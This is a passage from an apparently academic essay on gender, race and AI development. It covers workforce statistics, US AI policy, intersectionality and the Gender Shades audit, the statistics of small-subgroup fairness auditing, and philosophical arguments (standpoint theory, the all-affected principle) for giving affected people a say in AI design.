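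On 30 November 2026, leaders of both companies made announcements about the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which means making a model act as its developers intend. Anthropic had also paused the general release of its most advanced new models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

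On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Next Web's report on the proposal, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), credits the idea to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected that companies could easily game this measure.

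People who worry about AI may well welcome both announcements, but the executives who chose to slow down could also have chosen to speed up. The argument over the yardstick was largely between scientists and executives at two companies. The delay may not matter much anyway. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

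### Who works in AI

Most recent figures on women in AI jobs come from LinkedIn, which takes hiring information from its members' profiles (Axios, *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*, 2026). LinkedIn counts a business as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to The Persistent. Carrier Management (2026) and Burleigh's *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (2026) report LinkedIn's figures. Stanford HAI instead uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their published research, datasets, models and other output.

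| Group | Women's share | Coverage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI roles at AI companies | 27% | 27 countries | Carrier Management |
| AI roles at other companies | 31% | 27 countries | Carrier Management |
| Technology executives at AI companies | 13% | 27 countries | Burleigh |
| New hires in AI roles | 26% | US, 2025 | Burleigh |
| Heads of AI | 20% | US, 2025 | Burleigh |
| Members of technical staff | 18% | US, 2025 | Burleigh |
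| AI authors and inventors | 28% | US, 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors | 17.5% | Japan, 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors | 32% | Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Stanford HAI |

AI companies give many of their engineers and researchers the title "member of technical staff". According to WomenTech Network, the figures for particular job titles are shares of new hires, and the people already in those jobs may be a different mix. Zeki's data exclude China, and LinkedIn closed its last service for mainland China in 2023, so neither is much use for studying the companies behind almost a third of the notable models.

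Despite these gaps, the figures support the claim that men hold most of the jobs that involve making decisions about AI. They give less support to the idea that AI companies are unusual, because women hold nearly as large a share of AI roles there as elsewhere. The bigger difference is between AI work and other work, where women were half of new US hires. Part of the cause is that women are also a minority among people taking AI-related degrees. Stanford HAI found that the ratio of men to women among authors and inventors had barely changed in almost any country since 2010.

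Figures on race are much harder to find. Stanford HAI breaks down its authors and inventors by country, education, gender and specialism, but not by race. Its 2021 report did cover the race of US residents who completed AI doctorates in 2019, of whom 2.4 per cent were Black and 3.2 per cent Hispanic. Those figures are old and leave out international students, who earned most of the AI doctorates in North America that year. WIRED reported in November 2025 that Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing figures on staff diversity, so better data may not come soon.

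Having a job on an AI team does not guarantee influence over its decisions. For *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate*, Duan, Freeman and McNeese (2026) interviewed 30 AI professionals, 22 of them women, mostly in the United States. Almost all the women said that colleagues often interrupted or talked over them. One said she had developed everything in a project, but a senior researcher "asked where the male students were" on the grounds that they could solve the problem. Some of the men had noticed the pattern too. One recalled that the team dismissed a woman's suggestion to change a model's input, then seriously discussed a similar idea from a male engineer ten minutes later.

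Another man described a quality assurance engineer who raised an urgent safety concern in a meeting. Her colleagues dismissed it, and she had to take it up privately before anyone recognised that she was right. Women who learn to avoid meetings this way may get individual problems fixed, but they lose influence over the group's decisions.

Duan and colleagues gave priority to people who regularly worked in teams where men outnumbered women, so their interviews cannot show how common these experiences are across the industry. They also did not compare these teams with mostly female ones. Their interviews add to the employment figures a plausible explanation of how a woman can be on the team and still have little effect on the product. This explanation fits Koning and colleagues' finding that women's presence was associated with different patents only when women led the team.

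The participants discussed how AI might help, for instance by recording who first suggested an idea. Many feared that managers would use it for surveillance. One woman doubted that it would change anyone's mind, since a person who discriminates would ignore an alert.

### US policy on diversity and "woke AI"

The US government has moved against many programmes that employers use to diversify their staff. On 21 January 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity*, an order that revoked a 1965 requirement for federal contractors to take affirmative action. It also required contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. Trump argued that preferences based on race or sex are themselves discrimination and deny people opportunities they have earned. Supporters add that civil rights law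 protects individuals, so an employer who rejects the best candidate to improve a statistic wrongs that person, however unequal the industry is.

This is a serious objection to quotas and preferences, but a much weaker one to advertising jobs more widely or making sure that a team listens when a woman reports a safety problem.

Six months later, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". As one example of the problem, he cited a model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order did not name the company, but Google had paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people in February 2024 after similar complaints. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had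 failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

The Gemini case supports the order's defenders, because a developer had pursued diversity at the cost of accuracy. It also illustrates Wajcman's point that designers' assumptions become part of a product. Critics object to the remedy because the order's definition of neutrality singles out one set of ideas, with examples that include unconscious bias and intersectionality. A company that wants federal contracts might therefore hesitate to test whether its model treats Black women worse than other people, even though such a test is a way of seeking the truth.

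The order covers only federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may find it simplest to meet the government's terms everywhere. This gives the government, as a very large customer, some authority over how models behave, but gives none to the people whose benefits or visas an agency might assess with a model.

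### What other governments have promised

Many other governments have been adding gender to their AI policies. Adams and colleagues had researchers examine laws, strategies and government activity in 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. They found 55 countries with frameworks that address gender and AI, 29 of them new since the first edition of the index. Only 24 of the 55 (44 per cent) showed any evidence of implementation, compared with an average of 55 per cent across all subjects in the index.

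A framework can be a binding law or a statement of intent. Chile's national AI policy, updated in 2024, calls for developers to check for bias throughout the AI lifecycle and for more women in AI research and industry. The Dominican Republic has built a chatbot called SARA that directs women facing violence to shelters, legal help and an emergency line. The researchers relied on public evidence, so they may have missed work that governments did not publicise. Some of the newer policies had also had little time to take effect.

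In 36 of the 135 countries in the index, civil society organisations had a working way to take part in AI governance. Fewer than one in five countries required the government to disclose the algorithms it uses. If a council does not have to disclose that it uses software to score housing applications, applicants may not know about the software and so may not seek a say in its use.

### Diverse hiring and community authority

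Hiring more women and people of colour into AI jobs is worthwhile regardless of how it affects the products. Burleigh reports that the average AI job advertised in the United States pays about $177,000 a year, against roughly $80,000 for other jobs, and excluded groups deserve a fair chance at that money. More diverse teams may also notice different problems. But an employee's relationship to the company differs from that of the group they belong to.

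A woman who once claimed housing benefit might join a model developer as a member of technical staff, a job that typically pays about $245,000. She may spot a question on the claim form that confuses claimants, because it once confused her. However, today's claimants did not choose her and cannot replace her, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling them what she has seen. An error in the software also no longer threatens her home. If her manager overrules her, she can argue or resign, but the claimants will probably never know that she spoke up for them.

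The executives and scientists who publicly debated the pace of AI in late 2026 (Amodei, Altman, Brockman, Pachocki and Kaplan) are all men. If all five had been women, people outside their two companies would have had no more power to approve or reject the plans. But a council with an all-male software team could give claimants real authority by signing an agreement letting their organisation veto any scoring rule, although they would still need an engineer willing to explain what each rule does.

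## Intersectionality and the harms that averages hide

In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the workforce at its St. Louis assembly plant from 8,561 to 6,378. Under its union agreement, it laid off the newest workers first, and every Black woman in production lost her job. Before 1970, the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, according to the Eighth Circuit's decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. The layoffs reached back to workers hired in May 1968, so none of the women hired for production had enough seniority to stay.

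Five Black women sued, arguing that the layoff rule perpetuated GM's earlier discrimination. A federal district court considered sex and race separately. It noted that GM had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Those women were white, and some worked in the cushion room, making seats and upholstery, because state law limited women to nine hours a day and GM could send them home from there without stopping production. GM employed no Black women in that room. The court saw a viable race claim but recommended merging it with another lawsuit against GM. The plaintiffs replied that this would defeat the purpose of their case, which was about both sex and race.

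The court held that the Black women could sue GM over race or sex, "but not a combination of both". Its test for sex discrimination counted white women's jobs as evidence that GM hired women. A test for race discrimination would have covered Black men as well as Black women. Neither test isolates the Black women whom GM had kept off the assembly line and had not hired for the cushion room.

The plaintiffs might have lost even in a court that recognised Black women as a group. The appeals court did not fully accept the lower court's reasoning, but it upheld part of the result on other grounds after two new U.S. Supreme Court decisions. The Supreme Court had ruled that year that a genuine seniority system does not become unlawful merely because it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. The case is therefore better evidence of a blind spot in the district court's method than of how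 much it harmed these five women.

### Crenshaw and Collins on combined disadvantage

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used the case to criticise the "single-axis framework", which treats race and sex as separate sources of disadvantage. In her view, courts based their idea of sex discrimination on white women's experience and their idea of race discrimination on Black men's, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched one of the two.

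Kimberlé Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, may cause an accident. Similarly, a Black woman may suffer sex discrimination much as a white woman does, race discrimination much as a Black man does, both at once, or something that happens only to Black women. When people can't tell from the skid marks which driver was at fault, they tend to hold no driver responsible.

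Other courts made the opposite mistake. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical company on behalf of all its Black employees. The court found extensive racial discrimination but awarded back pay only to the women, because it thought their interests conflicted with those of Black men. Crenshaw knew she might seem inconsistent, since she objected both when courts treated Black women like everyone else and when they treated them as a separate group. She answered that Black women can be harmed in more than one way, so a court has to look at what happened before deciding whom to compare them with.

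In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins developed a broader account of power, the *matrix of domination*, which describes how systems such as racism, sexism and class inequality work together in a particular society. Most people are disadvantaged by some of these systems and advantaged by others. A white woman, for example, may be disadvantaged by sexism and advantaged by racism. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) lists three levels at which domination and resistance take place: personal, community and institutional. When a woman is refused housing benefit, the personal level includes her own history and what she believes she is entitled to, the community level includes neighbours who know how to appeal, and the institutional level includes the council that runs the scoring software.

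Collins also distinguished four domains in which power operates. The housing example can illustrate these too:

- *structural*: the laws and institutions that determine who owns homes and who qualifies for help;
- *disciplinary*: the routines officials use to manage people, such as fraud checks and risk scores;
- *cultural*: the ideas that make those routines seem reasonable, such as stereotypes about single mothers on benefits;
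- *interpersonal*: how an official treats the applicant across the desk.

A developer can change the risk score without touching the other three.

### What an average conceals

The district court's problem also arises in software testing. In a hypothetical audit, a company runs its face-analysis software on 1,000 photographs and counts the errors.

| Group | Faces | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
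| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All women | 400 | 45 | 11.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 300 | 40 | 13.3% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |

The company could truthfully advertise 94 per cent accuracy. An auditor who checked sex and skin colour separately would notice a problem but misjudge it, because the error rates for all women and for all darker-skinned people are high mainly due to the same 30 errors, which were made on darker-skinned women. If the company responded by collecting more photographs of women in the same proportions, three out of four new photographs would show lighter-skinned women, for whom the software already works fairly well.

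Adding the two disadvantages together underestimates the error rate for darker-skinned women. Compared with lighter-skinned men, being a woman adds four percentage points and having darker skin adds four, which predicts a rate of 9 per cent. The actual rate is 30 per cent. Multiplying the error rate by five for each disadvantage predicts 25 per cent, which is much closer. Whether a combined harm looks surprising therefore depends partly on whether the auditor adds or multiplies, so it is safer to report the group's own rate.

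The overall figure also depends on who is in the test. If the test included only 10 darker-skinned women and the software misclassified 3 of them, overall error would fall to 3.5 per cent without any change to the software.

Checking gender and skin tone separately can even miss a disparity completely. Suppose a system is tested on 100 people from each of the four combinations of gender and skin tone, and it makes 20 errors on lighter-skinned men, 20 on darker-skinned women and none on the rest. Its error rate would be 10 per cent for women, men, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people. Researchers call this *fairness gerrymandering*.

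### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known real audit of this kind. It tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that labelled faces as male or female. Existing test sets were unsuitable because about 80 per cent or more of the people in them had lighter skin. In one of them, only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women.

So the researchers built their own dataset from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as lighter-skinned and the three darkest as darker-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the dataset,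 or about 270 people.

The error rates below are calculated from accuracy figures AI News published. The last column shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates when researchers repeated the test in August 2018.

| Product | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5 points |
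| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 16.7 points |

The most striking case is Face++, which did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so darker skin alone did not explain its failures. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that separate analyses of race and gender could not have detected the gap of up to 34 points. Such analyses would have missed the gap's full size, but they would have given some warning of it.

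The photographs were evenly lit and showed people facing the camera, so the software may well have done worse on ordinary pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru also had to use the companies' two labels, male and female, which they acknowledged do not adequately represent transgender people. Like the airport body scanner, the software had no correct answer for some people, and the test could not count those errors because it used the same two labels.

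All three companies released new versions within about seven months of learning the results. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent in August 2018. The difference suggests that naming companies publicly helped, although five companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

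The original error rates are now out of date. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender labelling. Face recognition, which matches a face to an identity, is a different task from gender labelling. By the mid-2020s, the leading programs in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology failed to match far fewer than 1 per cent of good-quality photographs, but false matches were still more common for some demographic groups than for others.

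### Too many groups, too few people

Gender Shades divided people by two attributes and had hundreds of faces in each group. Adding attributes quickly makes groups that large impossible. Ten yes/no attributes produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groups, so a test set of 10,000 people leaves about ten in each, even if evenly spread. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three yes/no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities for a European audit, which gives 2,592 groups before age is included.

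With ten people in a group, chance has a large effect on the measured error rate. If the software's true error rate were 5 per cent in every group, about 88 of the 1,024 groups would still show a rate of 20 per cent or more, and about 12 would show 30 per cent or more. Chance can also hide real problems. A group with a true error rate of 30 per cent would show at most one error about one time in seven.

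One solution, proposed by Michael Kearns and colleagues, is to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the data. This makes the estimates more stable, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for small groups. For example, software might be right for 85 per cent of people overall but only 15 per cent of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The disparity of 0.70 becomes 0.007, which passes if the limit is 0.01. If auditors find more members of the group, raising its share to 2 per cent, the same software scores 0.014 and fails, so a company would have a reason not to look for them.

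They suggest deciding openly who bears the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes the software meets a standard until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes it does not. If the standard is 70 per cent accuracy and a group has ten members, the optimist's formula passes software that is right for only five of them, while the pessimist's fails software that is right for eight. The formulas are rough for such small groups, but they show the choice between making the company pay for more evidence and leaving the people in the group to live with the doubt.

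Newer methods account for this uncertainty when measuring disparities. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses different statistical tests for large and small groups and identifies a "no-power zone", where a group has too few members for the data to demonstrate unfairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a disparity that chance cannot plausibly explain. In the invented audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women is 27 points higher than for everyone else, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 36 points, so the score is 18, the lower end of the interval. If the audit had included only 10 darker-skinned women, with 3 errors among them, the gap would be the same but the interval would include zero, so the score would be zero.

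That keeps developers from reacting to noise, but a reader could easily mistake a score of zero for evidence that nothing is wrong. Crenshaw described how this can happen in court. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she could not rely on the company's overall figures for women or for Black workers. The number of Black women supervisors was only two below the expected level, and the court considered that shortfall too small to be sufficient evidence.

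Auditors can also investigate small groups in other ways. They can choose a few groups in advance, based on past complaints or known discrimination, and make sure each has enough members. They can also read individual files. If a council wrongly refuses three disabled Roma applicants, auditors can use each applicant's papers to show that the refusal was wrong, regardless of the group's statistics.

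### Do subgroup metrics capture intersectionality?

Many feminist scholars think that AI researchers have adopted intersectionality's focus on subgroups but left out most of its theory. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed 30 AI fairness papers found by searching for "intersectionality machine learning". Of these, 97 per cent dealt in some way with complexity, usually by looking at many social groups, but only 53 per cent discussed power. In one paper, the researchers created a variable for intersectional fairness by combining each person's ethnicity with their marital status.

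Even papers that discussed power often attributed it to the AI system and left out the people who built it. Ovalle and colleagues contrast these with a paper in which Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe ask who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. The sample was small, and 19 of the papers may have had only one reader each. But a search for the word "intersectionality" should have favoured papers that take the theory seriously, so the search method probably doesn't explain the neglect of power.

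*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) shows what a metric can leave out, using software that American landlords use to screen tenants by their eviction, arrest and credit records. Applicants have no comparable way to check whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Developers could equalise the software's error rates across every subgroup without giving tenants any of that information.

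Buolamwini and Gebru cited an investigation of 100 US police departments that found African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to have their faces searched with face recognition software. More accurate software should reduce mistaken identifications, but it does not change whom the police choose to search.

Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup metrics. They want researchers to explain why a group is at risk and to work with its members on what to do. This seems better than abandoning measurement, particularly since recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections and check one attribute at a time, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026). But researchers are extending the metrics to new kinds of system. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to models' answers to questions such as who stole some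 merchandise, and counts an answer as favourable when it does not pick the stereotyped group.

Defenders of metrics can point out that numbers make a harm provable to people who would rather not believe in it. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii could have dismissed an essay about racism and sexism in computer vision as opinion, but an error rate of 34.7 per cent for one group and 0.3 per cent for another on the same test was much harder to dismiss. Within months, the companies had improved their products. Numbers also let outsiders check whether a promised repair has worked.

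The women who sued General Motors also relied on numbers. One Black woman had worked at the plant before 1970, and by late 1973 there were 155 in a workforce of about 8,500. Those figures could show that something had gone wrong, but finding the cause required knowing about the nine-hour law, the hiring for the cushion room and the union agreement on layoffs. GM had stopped following the nine-hour law in 1970, but under the agreement the women it had hired since then were still among the first to be laid off. Equalising the layoff rates for one year would not have changed the agreement.

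## Arguments for giving affected people a say in design

Anyone who argues that affected people should have a say in design has to explain what this adds to treating them well. An auditor could discover that housing software wrongly refuses disabled Roma applicants, and an engineer could correct it, without either of them speaking to an applicant. Applicants who then got fair decisions might be content without a say.

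There are at least four arguments for giving affected people a say in design. Affected people may know things that designers need to know. They may have a democratic claim to influence decisions that change their lives. People who expose others to risk may have to answer to them. And institutions that shut some groups out of technology may owe those groups a share of power over it. People often treat these arguments as one because all four can support giving someone the same committee seat, but they justify giving different amounts of power to different people.

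### What affected people know

The argument from knowledge runs as follows:

1. To make a system work well, designers need to know how it will affect people's lives.
2. People who live with the effects tend to notice facts and ask questions that designers miss.
3. Designers cannot reliably get this knowledge without involving those people.
4. Therefore, designers who want a system to work well should involve them.

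The main philosophical defence of the second premise is standpoint theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces it to Hegel, who thought the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side, and to Marxists who thought the same about workers and owners. Feminists adapted the idea in the 1970s. Their version combines three claims that need separate defences.

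The least demanding claim is that knowledge is situated. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) used the phrase "god trick" for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. Every observer and every instrument, even a spy satellite's camera, sees in a particular way. When observers admit where they stand, other people can question them about it. Haraway called knowledge claims without a location "irresponsible" in the literal sense that nobody can be called to account for them. She thought relativists perform the god trick too, because treating every position as equal also lets them avoid responsibility for their own. She wrote partly because radical critics of science, herself included, had made it hard for feminists to talk about a real world at all.

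Standpoint theorists also need to claim that a subordinate position can bring an advantage if they are to prefer a housing applicant's view to a software engineer's. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) takes an explanation from Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the work of feeding, cleaning and caring for people, which freed men in the ruling groups to concentrate on abstract ideas. The better women did this work, the less those men noticed that it was work. The women who did it were in a good position to ask why it fell to them. Subordinate people also have to understand those above them to get by. For example, Māori had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonisers could manage without learning Māori.

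Patricia Hill Collins found a similar double view among people who work inside an institution without fully belonging to it. In *Learning from the Outsider Within*, Collins (1986) argued that many Black women academics had made creative use of their marginal position to develop Black feminist thought. A Black woman professor sees how her university makes decisions and what it assumes about people like her. The philosopher Uma Narayan has pointed out a "dark side" to this position. Many people cope with it by suppressing part of themselves at work, so their colleagues never hear what they know.

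The third claim is that nobody gets the advantage automatically. Harding distinguishes a perspective, which anyone has without effort, from a standpoint, which people achieve through shared political struggle. An applicant rejected by the housing software may assume that she filled in the form badly. If twenty rejected applicants compare their letters, they may notice that they all work irregular shifts. A company that interviews them one at a time will collect twenty perspectives. To develop a standpoint, the applicants would have to meet among themselves, as the office workers did in Marja Vehviläinen's study circles.

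Harding thinks that starting from such lives makes research more objective, by a standard she calls "strong objectivity". Repeating an experiment in several laboratories tends to reveal a bias peculiar to one of them, because its results differ from the others', but not a bias they all share. Scientists also tend to apply their checks only after someone has chosen the problem and defined the terms. Ten teams might confirm that a program predicts benefit fraud accurately, for example, without asking why the council chose that problem. Strong objectivity requires scientists to examine themselves and their choice of problem as critically as their subject.

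Harding writes that marginalised lives supply the problems and the research agendas, but "not the solutions". For example, applicants may be the first to ask why the council bought fraud software, but the answer may be in a budget paper that none of them has seen.

*Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes workshops in 2021 that turned Haraway's idea of situated knowledge into a design exercise. Participants considered which communities they felt accountable to, then designed imaginary machine learning systems. The exercise prompted them to reflect on their own position, much as Suchman's located accountability would. Nobody used the systems, so the workshops don't provide evidence that this reflection improves a product. They also show that designers can take situated knowledge seriously without giving affected people a say.

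### Does oppression bring knowledge?

The philosophers Helen Longino and Susan Hekman noticed a tension in standpoint theory, now called the *bias paradox*. If nobody can judge from a neutral position, nobody can judge neutrally that marginalised standpoints are better than others. Rebecca Kukla replies that a person's social position can be part of what justifies a belief, because people can perceive some things best from particular positions. Kristina Rolin argues that the paradox arises only if standards of judgement have to rest on beliefs held from no particular position. In practice, people in a given setting start with beliefs they are entitled to rely on until someone gives them a reason for doubt. For example, applicants and officials who disagree about the housing software may both accept dated letters and payment records as evidence.

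Rolin's reply seems good enough for most design disputes, but it means that people have to demonstrate the advantage case by case, and sometimes the officials will turn out to be right.

Other critics suspect standpoint theory of essentialism, because talk of "women's lives" suggests that all women share one outlook, probably that of white, middle-class academics. Harding answers that women's lives differ and often conflict, so there is no typical one to start from, and each can raise useful questions. She adds that thinkers can start from the lives of a group they don't belong to, as Hegel did with slaves and Marx with factory workers.

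This answers the charge of essentialism but weakens the third premise of the argument. If a male engineer can start his thinking from the lives of women on benefits, he might do it by reading about them. Harding wants more than that, and says women should be "active directors" of political movements' agendas. She also quotes Collins, who thinks other groups can help develop Black feminist thought but cannot produce it without Black women. The practical reason to involve the women themselves is that a reader can only learn what somebody has already written down.

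Haraway thinks there is good reason to trust the views of less powerful people, but she also warned of "a serious danger of romanticizing and/or appropriating the vision of the less powerful". Seeing from below takes skill, even for people in that position, and their views need the same critical examination as anyone else's. A designer who claims to speak for the oppressed may still be performing what Haraway called the "god trick", claiming to see everything from nowhere, while appearing to be on their side.

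Recent work in philosophy has narrowed the claim further. Lidal Dror concluded in 2023 that oppressed people do tend to know more about their oppression, because they usually have more relevant experience and more motivation to understand it. But Dror considers this a contingent tendency, since others could in principle learn most of what oppressed people know, except for what the experience itself is like. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a blog post from Cardiff University, distinguishes between reasons to seek evidence from oppressed people and reasons to defer to them, and leaves open whether there might be moral grounds for deference. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppression can bring an advantage in emotion as well as in knowledge.

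A designer needs only the contingent version. If applicants usually know more than engineers about how a refusal affects a family, it would be foolish not to ask them. But knowing more does not by itself give someone a right to decide. A retired fraud investigator may know far more about the software than any applicant, and nobody thinks this entitles her to choose it. An applicant who arrived in the city last week may know nothing about the system, so if she has a claim to a say, it must come from what she stands to lose, since the system could leave her homeless.

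The argument from knowledge also gives designers no reason to share decisions once they have learned what affected people know. A company could pay applicants well for a month of interviews, learn everything useful they knew and then make every decision itself.

### The all-affected principle

The democratic argument avoids this problem because it does not depend on what people know:

1. People should be able to influence decisions that significantly affect their interests.
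2. Some decisions about the design of AI systems significantly affect people who neither build nor buy them.
3. Therefore, those people should be able to influence those decisions.

The first premise is the *all-affected principle*. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote a precursor from Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle a modern form in 1970 and applied it only to governments, but many later writers extend it to companies and charities. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the principle is appealing because people without a say in what significantly affects their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

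Dahl thought that giving affected people a say was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could lead to strange conclusions. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out a more basic difficulty, which the philosopher Robert Goodin found in 2007. Suppose a council can afford only one of two programs, one that flags possible fraud among people who apply for housing benefit and one that finds eligible people who never apply. The first would change the lives of applicants and the second those of people who have not applied, so the council cannot know whom its decision will affect until it has made the decision, by which time it is too late to include them.

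One solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. That might be almost anyone, since the council could also spend the money on roads or give it to a hospital abroad. Goodin accepted this and concluded that the principle supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", and that people should look for a workable arrangement that comes close.

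Lagerspetz objects that this makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, which is what people wanted it for. An ideal with no boundaries does not help in choosing among imperfect boundaries. When a vote of all humanity is impossible, it does not follow that a vote of the whole country is better than a vote of one neighbourhood.

Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, and a million others may vote on it too. Goodin thought this would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. But random votes would not cancel out exactly. With a million random voters, the gap between the two sides would typically be around 1,000 votes, so the affected group would lose about one time in six even if it voted unanimously. People with nothing at stake also do not vote at random. Lagerspetz points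 out that they often have prejudices, or preferences about how their neighbours should live. If just 50.1 per cent of the million voted against the affected group, their majority of 2,000 would always defeat it, even if all 1,000 of its members voted together.

Several philosophers have sought a narrower test. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that living close together once mattered because neighbours had frequent, deep, wide-ranging and predictable dealings with each other, and that votes should now follow such dealings across borders. Either test would work for the council's software, which is likely to affect people who claim or might claim, but both would exclude few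 people for a general-purpose model with users in most countries.

Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare several ways to decide how much influence each person should have. One weights votes by how much a decision affects each person. Another gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions they care about most. The first resembles common practice in small organisations, such as parent–teacher associations, but it raises Dahl's worry that people who pay more tax would demand more votes.

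Even a vote that includes everyone can go badly for a minority. General Motors' seniority rule protected the jobs of about three quarters of the workers at its St. Louis plant, so a vote on the rule would have done little to help the 155 Black women there. Fung and Gray report similar objections from the political theorists Anna Stilz and Joseph Carens, who think rights often protect people's vital interests better than participation does.

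Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. When a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, people should investigate whether something is wrong. The remedy could be a vote, but it could also be a union, a right to speak at a meeting or a legal duty on the decision-maker to review the effects. This version avoids most of Goodin's problem, because nobody has to list every affected person in advance. However, it justifies giving affected people less say than many advocates of community-led design want.

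### Risks that other people impose

Accountability for risk is a narrower ground than democracy, because it concerns only possible harm and is directed at whoever causes it:

1. Anyone who exposes others to a risk of serious harm without their agreement should have to answer to them.
2. Some organisations that build or use AI systems expose people to such risks without their agreement.
3. To answer to people, an organisation must let them learn of the risk, object to it and get a change or redress when the objection is sound.
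4. Therefore, those organisations should give the people at risk the means to do this.

Good intentions do not remove the obligation to give affected people a say. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's roughly $100 million contribution to HIV and AIDS treatment in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal deaths increased sharply. Some observers blame the high pay in AIDS work, which they think drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. That explanation is open to dispute, and the programme may still have prevented more deaths than it caused. But pregnant women in Botswana bore part of the risk and had little opportunity to object. A similar problem arises when an AI company defends a product by its total benefits, but the product harms different people from those it helps.

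A critic can reply that everyone imposes risks on everyone else. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and traffic would stop if each pedestrian had a veto. Societies manage these risks through licences, insurance and the right to sue. So this argument may justify appeals and compensation without justifying a say in design.

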